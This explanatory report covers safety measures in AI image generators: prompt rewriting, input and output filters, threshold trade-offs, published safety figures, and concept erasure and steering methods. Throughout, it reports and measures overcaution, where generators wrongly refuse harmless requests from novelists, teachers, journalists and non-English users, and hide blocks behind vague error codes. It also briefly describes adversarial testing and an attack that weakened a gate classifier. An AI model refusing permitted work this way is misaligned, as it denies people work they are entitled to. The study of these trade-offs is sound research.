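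The comparison doesn't isolate safe completion either, because the thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search. OpenAI reports only totals across all kinds of harm, so the 58 missed pictures could be mostly gory scenes or mostly sexual deepfakes.

### Should the service tell the user?

Companies differ in when they show rewritten prompts. Microsoft returned DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt to developers with every picture. Google Cloud returns Imagen's rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* explains how customers can disable rewriting for Veo, Google's video generator. These options are for developers, so people using their apps may never learn that their prompts were changed.

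The Decoder quotes instructions that told ChatGPT to replace people's names even when the user asked it not to change the prompt. Its article *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls this arrangement "a stealth moderation system".

If a service reveals exactly which word it replaced, someone who wants the harmful picture knows what to rephrase. But even if the service hides the rewrite completely, that person will usually notice it, because the picture doesn't show what they wanted. A short notice such as "This picture leaves out part of your request because of our rules on violence" would help honest users without identifying the word, and would let users report bad rewrites.

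Rewriting a prompt without telling the user matters most when the user can't see the change in the picture. A user who asks for LeBron James on a horse will notice if the rider is someone else. The cartoon style also made the change fairly obvious when ChatGPT responded to prompts about election fraud. But a pupil who asks for a realistic picture of a famine or a battle, and gets one with the suffering removed, may think it is accurate. For a school project, a refusal would be better than a misleading picture.

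A silent substitute can also be worse than a refusal for someone in distress. If a user asks for a picture of self-harm and gets a sunny meadow, the service avoids making a dangerous picture but offers no help to a person who may need it. A refusal can include a helpline number, and so can a message sent with an openly substituted picture.

Rewriting works less well when the user supplies a photograph. For the pupil who wants a picture of a classmate stealing from a till, removing the classmate's name doesn't help, because the uploaded photograph shows the classmate's face. The service would have to ignore the photograph or change the scene, perhaps to show the classmate paying for a sandwich. That picture is harmless, but the pupil might assume the generator had misunderstood and try again. If the service refused and explained why, the pupil might reconsider, or might only word the request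 more carefully. A company could test this by showing some users a notice, others a refusal and others a silent substitute, then comparing how many try again.

Some requests have no acceptable milder version. When Grok refused to remove a woman's dress and then offered a "less explicit version", it was still offering to undress her. The same is true of requests for sexual pictures of children. The service should refuse these requests, because a milder result would still do some of the harm.

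## What do refusals and filters catch, and what do they wrongly block?

A service uses several checks to recognise harmful requests, and each works from different information. Suppose a crime novelist uploads a photograph of an alley and asks ChatGPT to add a body under a white sheet for a book cover. OpenAI's rules for the GPT-4o image generator generally allowed violence in creative and fictional work, so an ideal system would make the cover.

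The chat model first decides whether to call the image generator or write a refusal. It relies on its safety training, which has taught it to decline some kinds of request, and doesn't calculate a separate harm score. It can consider the whole conversation, including what the novelist has said about the plot, but it can't check the picture, which doesn't exist yet. To make the chat model stricter, OpenAI has to retrain it or change its instructions.

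An input filter can be a simple classifier that scores the prompt or uploaded photograph for each kind of harm. The service blocks the request if any score exceeds the threshold. For example, the word "body" in a prompt might raise the score for violence, while "empty alley" would not. Blocking a request at this stage also saves the computation needed to generate an image.

Output filters examine the finished picture. *OVERT* describes the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to compare each picture with a stored set of unsafe concepts and blocks any picture that is too similar to one of them. Most of the concepts are sexual, so the filter would probably allow the covered body, but it would also allow much bloodier scenes.

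In its 2026 systems, OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check the generator's inputs and outputs. The company trained this model to consider the intent of a prompt as well as the content rules, so in principle it can distinguish an image meant for a book cover from one meant to threaten a neighbour.

Each of these checks can block a request on its own, so adding another can reduce the number of harmful pictures that get through, but not the number of harmless requests the system blocks.

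### What a threshold exchanges

Engineers describe a filter's performance with three ratios:

recall = harmful items blocked / all harmful items

false positive rate = harmless items blocked / all harmless items

precision = harmful items blocked / all items blocked

Changing the threshold changes all three. The table uses the earlier invented example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and shows three thresholds for a filter that scores each request from 0 to 1.

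| Threshold | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 200 | 1,998 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 2 | 50 | 19,980 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 8 | 10 | 79,920 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops another 150 harmful requests and blocks about 18,000 more harmless ones, or 120 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 1,500 more harmless ones for each. The ratio rises because the remaining harmful requests look more and more like harmless ones.

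Precision also depends on how common the harmful cases are. OpenAI's detector for children in photographs uploaded to GPT-4o identified 97 percent of the children in its test but mistook about a fifth of the adults for children. In that test, 80 percent of the pictures it labelled "child" showed one, but the test set had more realistic pictures of children (1,113) than of adults (919). Most people who upload a portrait are probably adults. If only 100 of every 1,000 portraits showed a child, the same classifier would correctly label 97 of them and wrongly label about 180 adults, so its precision would fall to about 35 percent.

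Real scores can be low even for plainly harmful pictures. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's moderation model to choose pictures for a test of image editors. For each kind of harm, they took the unsafe pictures with the highest scores and the safe pictures with the lowest. The 330 unsafe pictures averaged only 0.33 out of 1, so at least 35 percent of them must have scored below 0.5 and would be missed by a threshold set there. A much lower threshold would catch more of them and flag hardly any of the safe pictures, which averaged 0.0009. But a real service also receives all the pictures with scores in between, which the researchers left out.

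### The cost of refusals in GPT-4o

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, it published figures on how often the safeguards let harmful content through and how often they blocked acceptable requests. It measured both kinds of error first with only the input and output filters, then with the chat model's refusals added. It used three sets of prompts: conversations from outside testers who had tried to get round the safeguards, computer-generated conversations with the same aim, and prompts meant to resemble real use. The table shows the percentage of errors, calculated from OpenAI's scores.

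| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Computer-written | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Realistic use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by 8.5 points, about five times as much. On the computer-written prompts, the increase in wrongful refusals was more than eleven times the reduction in unsafe output. These ratios don't convert directly into numbers of requests, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it calculated each rate from all the conversations or only from the relevant ones.

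Chat refusals had most of their effect on violent, abusive and hateful pictures, where they reduced unsafe output on the outside testers' prompts from 8.6 to 4.8 percent, but wrongful refusals rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. For erotic content, unsafe output fell only from 2.9 to 2.1 percent, and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8 to 11.6 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's rules on violence depended on context, which the chat model has to assess before the picture is generated. The rules allowed fictional violence but not some realistic gore, and hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures but not in propaganda.

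Chat refusals made little difference to either error on the prompts that resembled real use. Wrongful refusals stayed below 1 percent, so they seem to be uncommon outside sensitive subjects. The unsafe rate was the highest of the three sets, which is surprising for prompts meant to represent ordinary use, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

Whether preventing one harmful picture justifies five wrongful refusals depends on how harmful the picture is. A novelist who is wrongly refused loses a few minutes or buys a stock photograph, while the subject of a sexual deepfake may suffer for years. A single threshold for all kinds of harm would ignore this difference.

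### Images 2.5, category by category

OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system, released in September 2026, with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. Each prompt led to a harmless picture, a block, or a harmful picture that reached the user. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, as percentages of the prompts in each category. The last column shows the harmful pictures that Images 2.0 let through on the same test.

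| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
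| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 2.08 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.64 |

The system blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts but only 9.2 percent of the political ones. Most of the political prompts still produced a harmless picture, and few harmful ones got through, so the block rates alone don't show how lenient the system was on each topic. A generator can respond to a prompt for political propaganda with a harmless picture of a rally, but it apparently has fewer ways to do this with a sexual prompt.

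The prompts that did not end in a harmless picture better show how well the filters worked. Among these, about one in 170 sexual prompts led to a harmful picture on the user's screen, compared with more than one in five prompts about wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the picture itself, whereas a diagram of how to commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

Another test of OpenAI's previous model, GPT Image 2, gave a far worse result for harm of this kind. Zhu and colleagues asked it for forged records, imitation app screens and dangerous diagrams, and it produced about 895 strongly harmful pictures per 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's figure for Images 2.0, which uses the same model, was about 25 per 1,000 wrongdoing prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and developers who use the model directly may not get all of ChatGPT's checks. Zhu and colleagues also judged pictures by how well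 they would serve a harmful purpose, while OpenAI judged them by whether they broke its rules. A convincing imitation of a banking app may be harmful without breaking those rules. The 1.09 percent figure is also based on OpenAI's own definition of harmful.

The improvement from 1.64 to 1.09 percent could also be chance. OpenAI ran the same prompts through both models and used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the outcomes differ. None of the changes in harmful pictures shown was statistically significant. The percentages for sexual prompts, for example, would fit 193 prompts with four failures by the old model and one by the new. Even if only three outcomes had changed, all for the better, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. The extremism percentages would fit 39 prompts with one failure by the old model and none by the new. However,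 the overall increase in harmless pictures, from 75.2 to 77.0 percent, was significant.

The second model in the release, Flare, let through 1.41 percent. It made more harmless pictures (79.4 percent) than Sunburst, and the system blocked fewer of its requests.

The biggest gap in these results is that they don't show how often the system wrongly refuses permitted requests, such as the novelist's, because every prompt in the test was meant to break the rules. Two services could both score 1.09 percent while one wrongly refused 1 percent of difficult but permitted requests and the other refused 15 percent. The GPT-4o results show that this range is realistic. OpenAI labels both harmless pictures and blocks "higher is better", but the three outcomes add up to 100 percent, so one can often rise only if the other falls. If OpenAI lowered its thresholds, the column that most readers look at would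 improve, but no column would show the additional wrongful refusals.

OpenAI measured how often its systems wrongly blocked permitted prompts in the GPT-4o addendum and again for Sora 2. It could do the same here by adding permitted prompts on the same subjects to the test and reporting how many the system blocked. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6, the November version, and another for the classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, so the September figures are no longer the company's latest.

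### What one percent means at this scale

OpenAI doesn't publish how many of its users' 4 billion weekly pictures come from prompts like those in its test. If the share were 0.1 percent, an invented figure, that would be 4 million pictures a week. At a failure rate of 1.09 percent, users would see about 43,600 harmful pictures a week. At Flare's rate, they would see about 56,400.

Growth in use can offset much of the benefit of better filtering. In early September, OpenAI reported a weekly total of more than 3 billion pictures. With the same invented share, 3 billion pictures and Images 2.0's 1.64 percent rate would mean 49,200 harmful pictures a week. The rate fell by a third, but the number of pictures rose by a third within two months, so the weekly number of harmful ones would have fallen by only 11 percent.

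Wrongly blocking ordinary requests is the more common error in absolute terms. If the system did this to 0.7 percent of them, as GPT-4o did on realistic prompts, that would mean about 28 million wrongful blocks a week. Most would matter little, and some users would get their picture on a second attempt.

### Pictures matter less than words

Yang and colleagues tested how much the uploaded picture and the editing instruction each affect whether a request is blocked. They combined each of their 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with nine fixed instructions, which made 5,940 requests. Three instructions were ordinary, such as cropping or adjusting the brightness, three asked the editor to obscure or soften anything sensitive, and three asked it to add harmful content or make it more prominent. The researchers sent the requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini,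 among other systems. The table shows the percentage that each system blocked.

| Uploaded picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary edit | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Obscure or soften | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Safe | Add or emphasise harm | 86.9 | 81.5 |
| Unsafe | Ordinary edit | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Unsafe | Obscure or soften | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Unsafe | Add or emphasise harm | 87.3 | 81.7 |

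Whether either system blocked an edit depended mainly on the instruction rather than the picture. They blocked harmful instructions about as often for a landscape as for a picture of violence, and they allowed more than three-quarters of ordinary edits to unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues count these allowed edits as failures but acknowledge that this is debatable, since brightening a violent photograph doesn't create new harm.

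Refusals to obscure unsafe content are harder to defend. Each system rejected about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften an unsafe picture. Such a refusal could prevent a newspaper's picture editor from hiding a victim's face.

Some blocking seems to depend on particular words. The GPT system refused every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation model gave the two the same score.

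Sexual pictures were the exception. The GPT system allowed 14.8 percent of all edits to unsafe sexual pictures, compared with 60.4 percent for safe pictures in the same category. For hate, it allowed 68.1 percent of edits to unsafe pictures and 65.9 percent for safe ones, so the hateful content seems to have made no difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this contrast to nudity detection, which companies have used for more than a decade. Recognising a hateful picture often requires knowing what a symbol means and who is using it.

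Published policies were a poor guide to what the systems blocked. The researchers found that OpenAI's policies explicitly covered political content, while Google's general policy did not address it. Yet Gemini allowed only 34.8 percent of the edits to unsafe political pictures, compared with 70.4 percent for the GPT system.

They also tested Alibaba's Qwen editor both as a paid online service and as a model running on their own computers. The service blocked 11.8 percent of the requests with unsafe pictures and 1.7 percent of those with safe ones, while the downloaded model blocked nothing. For requests to edit unsafe sexual pictures, the service blocked 61.9 percent. Since the model was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the checks the service adds.

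The researchers also tested the image editors on 200 everyday photographs. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the harmless edits to these, and the GPT system blocked 0.7 percent. The paper compares these rates with 14.0 and 11.5 percent in the main test, but those averages include requests to blur unsafe pictures. For safe pictures alone, the main test's rates were about 10.9 and 7.0 percent. Gemini was therefore about three times as likely to wrongly block an edit to a safe picture on a sensitive theme as an edit to an everyday photograph, and the GPT system was about ten times as likely.

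All nine instructions had to suit any picture, so the test leaves out cases where a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence are harmful together. The picture of the classmate at the till is one such case, and a system that relies mostly on the wording would probably miss it.

### Do safer services refuse more harmless requests?

Companies' published rates are hard to compare because each company chooses its own prompts and judges the results by its own rules. *OVERT* tested generators from four companies on the same prompts. A language model wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that sounded risky, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The researchers removed any that seemed harmful and kept only those that an open model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. They tested the generators on 1,800 of these and on 1,785 harmful versions, using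 a smaller sample for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. In the table, a safe result on a harmful prompt means a refusal or a harmless picture.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Safe result on harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 35.9 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
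| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5 | 57.2 | 67.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its output filter | 2.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 |

Generators that refused more harmless prompts generally also gave more safe results on harmful ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across models and groups of topics. Part of that correlation may come from the topics. The researchers made each harmful prompt from a harmless one, so a topic that leads every service to refuse more often will raise both rates.

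Safer generators don't always refuse more harmless prompts. On average, the developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and was safer than both on harmful ones. The researchers credit its text filter, which used a language model and could make better use of context. FLUX relied on checking the finished picture. It refused 97.0 percent of the harmful violent prompts but also 86.5 percent of the harmless ones. It refused only 10.0 percent of the harmful prompts about individuals' privacy. The FLUX results may also reflect the researchers' decision to use its lowest safety tolerance setting.

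DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and DALL-E 3 for developers shared an image model, so their results differ because of the checks. The ChatGPT version gave safe results on 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 33 points more of the harmless ones. The researchers suspect OpenAI used the same filters in both but made them stricter in ChatGPT because it serves the general public. ChatGPT's own refusals could also explain much of the gap, since the chat model's refusals wrongly blocked many additional prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4o tests.

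Two of the generators refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. ChatGPT refused 74.0 percent of the harmless prompts and 67.0 percent of the harmful ones, and FLUX refused 72.5 and 58.4 percent. In one pair, the refused prompt was harmless and described smuggling in a video game, while the accepted prompt was harmful and described a realistic meeting of smugglers.

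Rewriting harmless prompts about illegal activities cut ChatGPT's refusal rate to 3.0 percent, but people judged that only 44.0 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts about sexual content, 66.2 percent kept it.

The refusal rates in *OVERT* are much higher than users would see in everyday use, because the researchers looked for prompts that were likely to be refused. Some of the "harmless" prompts are also arguably not harmless. Judges found harmful content in 21 percent of Imagen 3's results for the "harmless" copyright prompts. The generators tested are also old now. OpenAI planned to retire DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

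### Who loses work to the filters?

Refusals affect writers and game designers because their stories contain crimes, injuries and frightening places. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, includes a request for a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, which GPT Image 2 refused to draw. Some harmless requests in the test succeeded on a second attempt, so refusals may be partly random.

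Image generators can refuse journalists and teachers harmless pictures because the subject is sensitive. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compared prompts across languages and countries. DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts in simplified Chinese about China, 66 percent of those in traditional Chinese about Taiwan, 52 percent in Ukrainian about Ukraine and 50 percent in Russian about Russia. For English-speaking countries, the rate was below 17 percent. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only after 25 failed attempts, so the refusal rate for a single attempt would have been higher. Google's Imagen 3 produced pictures for every prompt in the study.

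The gap may reflect extra caution about countries with wars or disputed borders, or a filter that works less well outside English. Either way, a teacher in Kyiv preparing a lesson on elections would have had more trouble than one in Chicago.

Google's newer generators have sometimes been less permissive. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 percent of requests, including 44.0 percent of those about race and 29.9 percent of those about religion. The figure for GPT Image 2 was 0.3 percent. Declining to illustrate a stereotype might be reasonable, but Nano Banana 2 also refused neutral prompts. For example, it failed on all three attempts to generate a picture of the social environment for women in Bangladesh.

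These refusals can also distort measurements of bias. A generator that refuses the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes looks less biased than one that answers every prompt. The researchers caution that, because of its refusals, Nano Banana 2's average bias score is based on a different set of prompts from the other generators' scores.

There is less evidence on medicine. *OVERT* exempts sex education and wellness from its definition of harmful sexual content, so health teachers might send some of the prompts it counts as harmless. Imagen 3 refused 68.0 percent of the harmless prompts in the sexual category, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 62.0 percent. None of these studies gives a separate rate for anatomical drawings, surgical training or pictures of skin conditions, although a filter that responds to bare skin or blood could easily block all three.

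Wrongly blocked satire is hard to count because satire often resembles what the rules forbid. The Images 2.5 test puts religious satire in its mixed "other" category, where the system blocked 23.9 percent of prompts. OpenAI counts all those blocks as successes. Measuring how often the system blocks permitted satire, such as a cartoon of a saint that falls within the rules, would require counting it separately from forbidden pictures.

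Users don't always find out that a filter has blocked their prompt. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested several companies' generators with prompts and recorded the error codes. Most services had a code for filtered content, but Nano Banana returned an "unknown" error for prompts that other services rejected on content grounds. Nano Banana 2 sometimes returned text instead of a picture. A designer who gets an unknown error may retry, blame the connection or report a fault, but is unlikely to complain about a wrongful refusal. If the company relies on complaints to find false positives, it will undercount them.

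## Can harmful abilities be removed from the model itself?

A filter blocks some of a generator's output but doesn't change what the generator can make. Developers can also change the generator itself so that it no longer draws a naked body or a bleeding wound, even when a user requests one. But the same network that draws nudity also draws bare shoulders, medical diagrams and three red cups, so a change aimed at one subject can make the generator worse at drawing others.

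### Four places to intervene

Before training, developers can use classifiers to score every picture in the data and delete those above a threshold. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered data, and *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the older version 1.4. The unsafe rate fell from 72.6 to 48.8 percent on sexual prompts, but rose from about 28 to 34 percent on violent prompts and from 32.8 to 36.3 percent on political ones. This pattern would fit a filter aimed mainly at sexual pictures, but the two versions also have different text encoders, so filtering may not explain all of it. Friedrich and colleagues found that a model trained without unsafe pictures still produced some, so filtering does not remove the ability completely.

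Concept erasure changes the noise-removing network of a finished model. In ESD, a method from 2023, the developer freezes one copy of the model and trains another. The frozen copy estimates the noise with and without a word such as "nudity", and the difference between the estimates shows how the word changes the picture. The second copy learns to shift its estimate in the opposite direction when it receives the same word. Because the change is stored in the model's weights, generation needs no extra step.

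Safety training can also target the text encoder, which turns prompts into numbers. The developer collects pairs of similar prompts, one unsafe and one safe, then trains the encoder to give each unsafe prompt roughly the numbers it originally gave the safe one. A second training goal keeps the numbers for harmless prompts close to their original values.

PromptSafe is a lighter version that doesn't change the encoder. It puts a "soft prompt", a learned list of numbers that corresponds to no real word, in front of the user's text. Jing and colleagues trained it on 572 unsafe prompts and safe versions of them written by GPT-4o. Training adjusted the soft prompt until the network's noise estimate for each unsafe prompt resembled its estimate for the safe version.

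Steering leaves the trained model unchanged and acts while it draws. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, explain the best-known method, Safe Latent Diffusion, which adds a term to the ordinary guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅) − μ · (ε(x_t, h) − ε(x_t, ∅))]

As before, x_t is the noisy picture, y the prompt, ∅ the empty marker and s the guidance weight. The new symbols are h, a text naming harmful things, and μ, which sets how strongly to steer away from them. In the earlier example, the estimate for one pixel was 0.5 without a prompt and 0.6 with one, and a weight of 5 gave 1.0. If the harmful text alone would give 0.56 and μ is 1, the result is 0.5 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.7. The subtraction removes the part of the prompt's effect that it shares with the harmful text and keeps the rest.

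### What the usual scores missed

Papers on these methods usually report FID and CLIPScore for harmless prompts, and neither score counts the cups.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, retested safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA's 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. A text-encoder method called DES lowered the original model's TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, and from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food. The usual scores had suggested almost no loss, as FID improved slightly from 17.2 to 16.2 and CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 25.5.

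In the table, the unsafe rate is an average over five sets of harmful prompts, four of them adversarial. The last four columns give the percentage of TIFA questions answered correctly.

| Method | What it changes | Unsafe rate (%) | CLIPScore | All questions | Objects | Counts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.6 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 78.9 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | Steering | 59.8 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
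| RECE | Erasure | 18.1 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 50.9 |
| MACE | Erasure | 7.4 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.0 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 51.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.4 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 44.5 | 41.9 |
| SAGE (Yousaf and colleagues) | Text encoder | 1.2 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 53.8 |

AdvUnlearn had the lowest unsafe rate but lost 19 points on counts and 11 on positions. On GenEval, the original model drew two requested objects together 34.9 percent of the time, but MACE did so only 8.8 percent of the time. Scores fell more on long prompts than on short ones. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, DES scored 44.5 against 56.1 for the original, a relative loss of about a fifth, compared with 6 percent on TIFA.

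"Illusion" is a slightly strong word here, because CLIPScore did register the damage. It ranks the nine safety methods in the full comparison in the same order as TIFA does, apart from one tie. But DES lost only one point out of 26.5 on CLIPScore, which looks negligible, while it lost nearly five points on TIFA. CLIPScore also did not show where the damage was. DES's score was about the same for food as for categories that had hardly suffered.

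### Prompts drawn together

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. One can picture the encoder's numbers for each prompt as a point in space, with prompts of similar meaning near one another. They measured how widely the points for harmless prompts were spread:

S = average of ‖z_i − z̄‖²

where z_i is the point for prompt i and z̄ is the average of all the points. After DES training, S was only 80 percent of its original value, and after AdvUnlearn training 72 percent. If "three red cups" and "two red cups" end up at almost the same point, the network that draws the picture has little to tell it which the user wanted.

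The researchers also checked whether each prompt kept the same five nearest neighbours. Under DES, the categories of prompt that had drawn together most, or changed neighbours most, generally lost most on TIFA, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.90. Food prompts had contracted to 68 percent of their original spread. Ordinary safety training allows this because it compares each harmless prompt only with its own old position. Many small movements, each penalised only slightly, can still distort the distances between prompts.

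Their own method, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES training. One applies when the spread falls below its original value, and the other when prompts that were close lose their relative similarity. With SAGE, the spread stayed at 96 percent, TIFA recovered to 75.4, and the unsafe rate hardly rose. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the arrangement of the points and the score then rose.

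The explanation can't cover every method, however. MACE edits the drawing network, yet it lost nearly 14 points. SAGE also did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and 12.2 percent of the harmful prompts still worked. The generators tested are also old. The original model got only 36.9 percent of GenEval's counting prompts right, so the experiments don't show how much a current generator, which can count, would lose.

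### How hard to push

Most of these methods have a setting that trades safety against fidelity. In PromptSafe, this is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much training emphasises moving away from unsafe content over leaving harmless prompts alone. Jing and colleagues tried nine values, six of which appear here with results for sexual prompts.

| Safety weight | Unsafe rate (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
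| 0.1 | 66.5 | 26.33 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 25.96 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 24.54 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 24.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 20.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 21.17 |

The first increase, from 0.1 to 0.2, removed more than three-quarters of the unsafe pictures and lowered the CLIP score by about a third of a point. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share of unsafe pictures by another five percentage points but lowered the CLIP score by almost four points. A CLIP score of 20.34 is lower than that of any method in the comparison by Yousaf and colleagues, where methods scoring around 22 had lost a fifth of their TIFA score. The two tests used different prompts, but a generator at this setting probably fails to show much of what people ask for.

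Jing and colleagues avoided most of the loss in prompt faithfulness by adding a gate, a small classifier that estimates how toxic the prompt is and scales the soft prompt accordingly, down to almost nothing for a harmless prompt. The complete system had an unsafe rate of 2.4 percent over four kinds of harm. Its CLIP score was 26.30, compared with 26.56 for the original model and 22.55 for the system without the gate. With the gate, however, safety depends on the classifier, as it does with an input filter. When the researchers attacked the gate directly, the share of malicious prompts it recognised fell from 99.1 to 69.6 percent.

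The exchange also differs from one generator to another. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested steering on newer open models. They took 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, recorded a language model's internal numbers for each, and averaged the differences to get one direction, v, that leads from unsafe to safe. With the help of 27,000 harmless texts, they translated v into the numbering used by each image generator's text encoder. During generation they added it to the encoder's output:

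h′ = h + α · v

where h is the original output for the prompt and α is the strength. The target generator's developer doesn't need a collection of unsafe prompts, because only the language model receives them. The table shows results with the Llama language model and the translation method that usually gave the lowest unsafe rates. For comparison, it includes steering in a random direction.

| Generator | Unsafe, original (%) | Unsafe, steered (%) | Unsafe, random direction (%) | CLIP similarity, original | CLIP similarity, steered |
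|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 3.8 | 28.1 | 0.319 | 0.308 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 3.5 | 29.9 | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 0.332 | 0.297 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 0.2 | 17.1 | 0.319 | 0.249 |

Flux1-Schnell became much safer with small measured side effects. Z-Image-Turbo produced almost nothing unsafe, but its match with harmless prompts fell by more than a fifth and its FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5. With a gentler translation, its unsafe rate was 10.5 percent and its CLIP similarity was 0.287.

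The random direction barely changed the safety of the two Flux models, so their improvement came from the chosen direction. For Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the random direction removed more than 40 percent of the unsafe pictures, but it also made pictures match harmless prompts clearly less well. Part of these two models' apparent safety therefore probably came from damaged pictures, as it did for the older diffusion models that Leng and colleagues tested.

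Poppi and colleagues measured fidelity only with CLIP similarity and FID. TIFA revealed a lot about DES, so testing object counts and positions might also show a larger loss for Flux1-Schnell than the small one they reported.

### When one safeguard weakens another

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that combining several categories of harm in the harmful text, such as sexual, violent and hateful content, can weaken the protection. The researchers ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different harmful texts and measured the percentage of unsafe pictures.

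| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven kinds of harm | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering removed nearly all the sexual pictures with the matching text, but almost half the pictures were unsafe when the text included all seven kinds of harm.

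One reason is that each kind of harm has its own direction in the space of noise estimates, and moving away from one can mean moving towards another. This would explain why steering away from hate made the results for sexual prompts slightly worse than no steering. The other is that combining directions dilutes them. If seven directions were unrelated and the program averaged them, each harm would get only a seventh of the push. Safe Latent Diffusion puts all the words into one text instead of averaging, but Xiang and colleagues found a similar weakening when they measured how much of each direction survived.

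Their remedy is to choose one harm to steer away from at each step. The program calculates the angle between the direction of the prompt and the direction of each harm, then picks the harm with the smallest angle. On one set of harmful prompts, this lowered the unsafe rate from 25.2 to 9.8 percent, with almost the same FID and CLIPScore as ordinary steering. Having GPT-4o choose the category once, before generation, was less reliable. The unsafe rate was 12.3 percent on the same prompts but 20.1 percent on another set, where steering away from all the harms gave 15.7 percent.

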